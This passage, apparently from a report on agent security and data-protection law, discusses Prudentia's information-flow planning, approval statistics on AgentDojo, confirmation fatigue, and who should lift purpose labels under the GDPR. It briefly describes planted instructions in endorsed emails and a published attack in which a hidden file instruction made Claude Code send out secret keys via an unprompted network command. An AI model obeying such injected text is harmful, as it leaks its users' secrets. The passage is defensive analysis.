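Some over-restriction is avoidable because it arises when a planning model that doesn't know the policy reads data it could have left alone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) addresses this with Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and gives the model each tool's policy and the conversation's current label. Before the model opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why and list the tool calls it intends to make next. Ordinary software still checks every call, so a bad plan leads to a refusal rather than a leak. With purpose labels, such a planner might leave the research file closed until it had sent the reminders.

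Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which means treating it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any planted instruction the user has overlooked.

Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows how many tasks each agent could complete without asking anyone.

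| Agent | Tasks completed with no human approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with IFC | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals on average across the whole benchmark. FIDES completed 75.7% but needed 36.8 approvals. No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the calls that failed the policy check in successful runs and assumed that a user would have approved them. The tests therefore don't show how carefully users would review such requests.

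People who see frequent prompts may start approving them without much thought. Kolluri and colleagues cite studies of this confirmation fatigue from 2011 and 2016. Both predate language-model agents, so they support the concern but give no error rate for approving an agent's actions. At the clinic, a receptionist asked to approve every unfamiliar email address might see dozens of new patients' addresses before the stranger's in case one.

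Approval also covers only the actions that the developers thought to include. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before many commands that could contact unknown servers but ran one apparently harmless network command without asking. In a published attack, an instruction hidden in a file got the agent to send out secret keys with that command.

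Sending a person fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it doesn't give them the information they need to answer the ones that remain. For example, a receptionist asked whether a note may leave the treatment record can read the whole note and still not know what the clinic promised its patients.

### Declassification as a legal judgement

Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data but not declassify private data. Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because its appropriateness depends heavily on the situation, and they think approval of individual tool calls captures that better. Data protection law supports their caution, because removing a purpose label usually amounts to drawing one of two legal conclusions.

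One reason to lift a label is that the data is no longer personal. Suppose a clinic's agent reads the month's records and writes, "Forty patients missed an appointment." Probably nobody could identify a patient from that, but in a small town, "One child missed treatment for an abscess" could identify the child. Even without names, data is still personal under the GDPR if someone can use additional information to link it to an individual, and the clinic has the patient list. Software can delete names or withhold counts below a certain number, but a person has to choose that number and be able to justify it.

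The other conclusion is that a new use is compatible with the original purpose, as with the clinic's telephone survey about waiting times. An "appointments only" label correctly blocks the calls until someone has weighed the compatibility factors in Article 6(4). The label doesn't record what patients expected when they gave their numbers. If the clinic decides that the survey is compatible, an engineer adds "survey" to the permitted purposes. The technical change is the same, and all later checks pass, whether or not anyone has weighed the factors.

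Robust declassification, as in FIDES, doesn't fill this gap, because a trusted manager can still make an unlawful decision.

Four kinds of decision-maker lift labels in the published systems, and they leave different records:

| Who lifts the label | What the decision covers | What a regulator might find |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, as in Meta's reclassification | A data flow, each time it runs | The change to the code or settings, if the company keeps old versions |
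| User, as in Prudentia's endorsements | One piece of data or one tool call | The approval, and perhaps the text on the screen at the time |
| Policy author, as in APPA's rules for answers from a branch | A type of data or use, in every later task | The rule and its date, with reasons only if the author wrote them down |
| Model, as in GIF | One action | The model's input and its answer |

An engineer may know exactly where the data goes but not have read the privacy notice. A user knows the task, but usually has only a few seconds to decide and wants to finish it. A model could read both the notice and the message, and might well give a sensible answer, but its explanation alone isn't enough for the operator to show that a use was lawful.

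The policy author is in the best position to decide whether data may be used for a new purpose, because they have time to consult the privacy notice and a lawyer before any data moves. Individual approvals suit narrower questions, such as whether a particular note reveals a diagnosis.

APPA's design is useful for such approvals. When a call fails a check, a fixed rule, a person or a model can authorise it, within limits the operator set in advance. As in Agent libOS, the authorisation covers that exact call once and leaves the label in place. The log matches every exception to its authorisation, so an investigator could count the exceptions and examine each one. This would be much harder if someone had removed the label. The log would show who allowed each exception, but the operator would have to add the legal reasons.

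In a small clinic, the same manager may write the policy, use the agent and want the advertising. To allow the upload in case three, this manager might add "advertising" to the permitted purposes of every phone number. Software can't determine whether that change is lawful, but it can require a written reason before saving it. The manager would then have to explain how offers for tooth whitening fit a notice that mentions only appointments.
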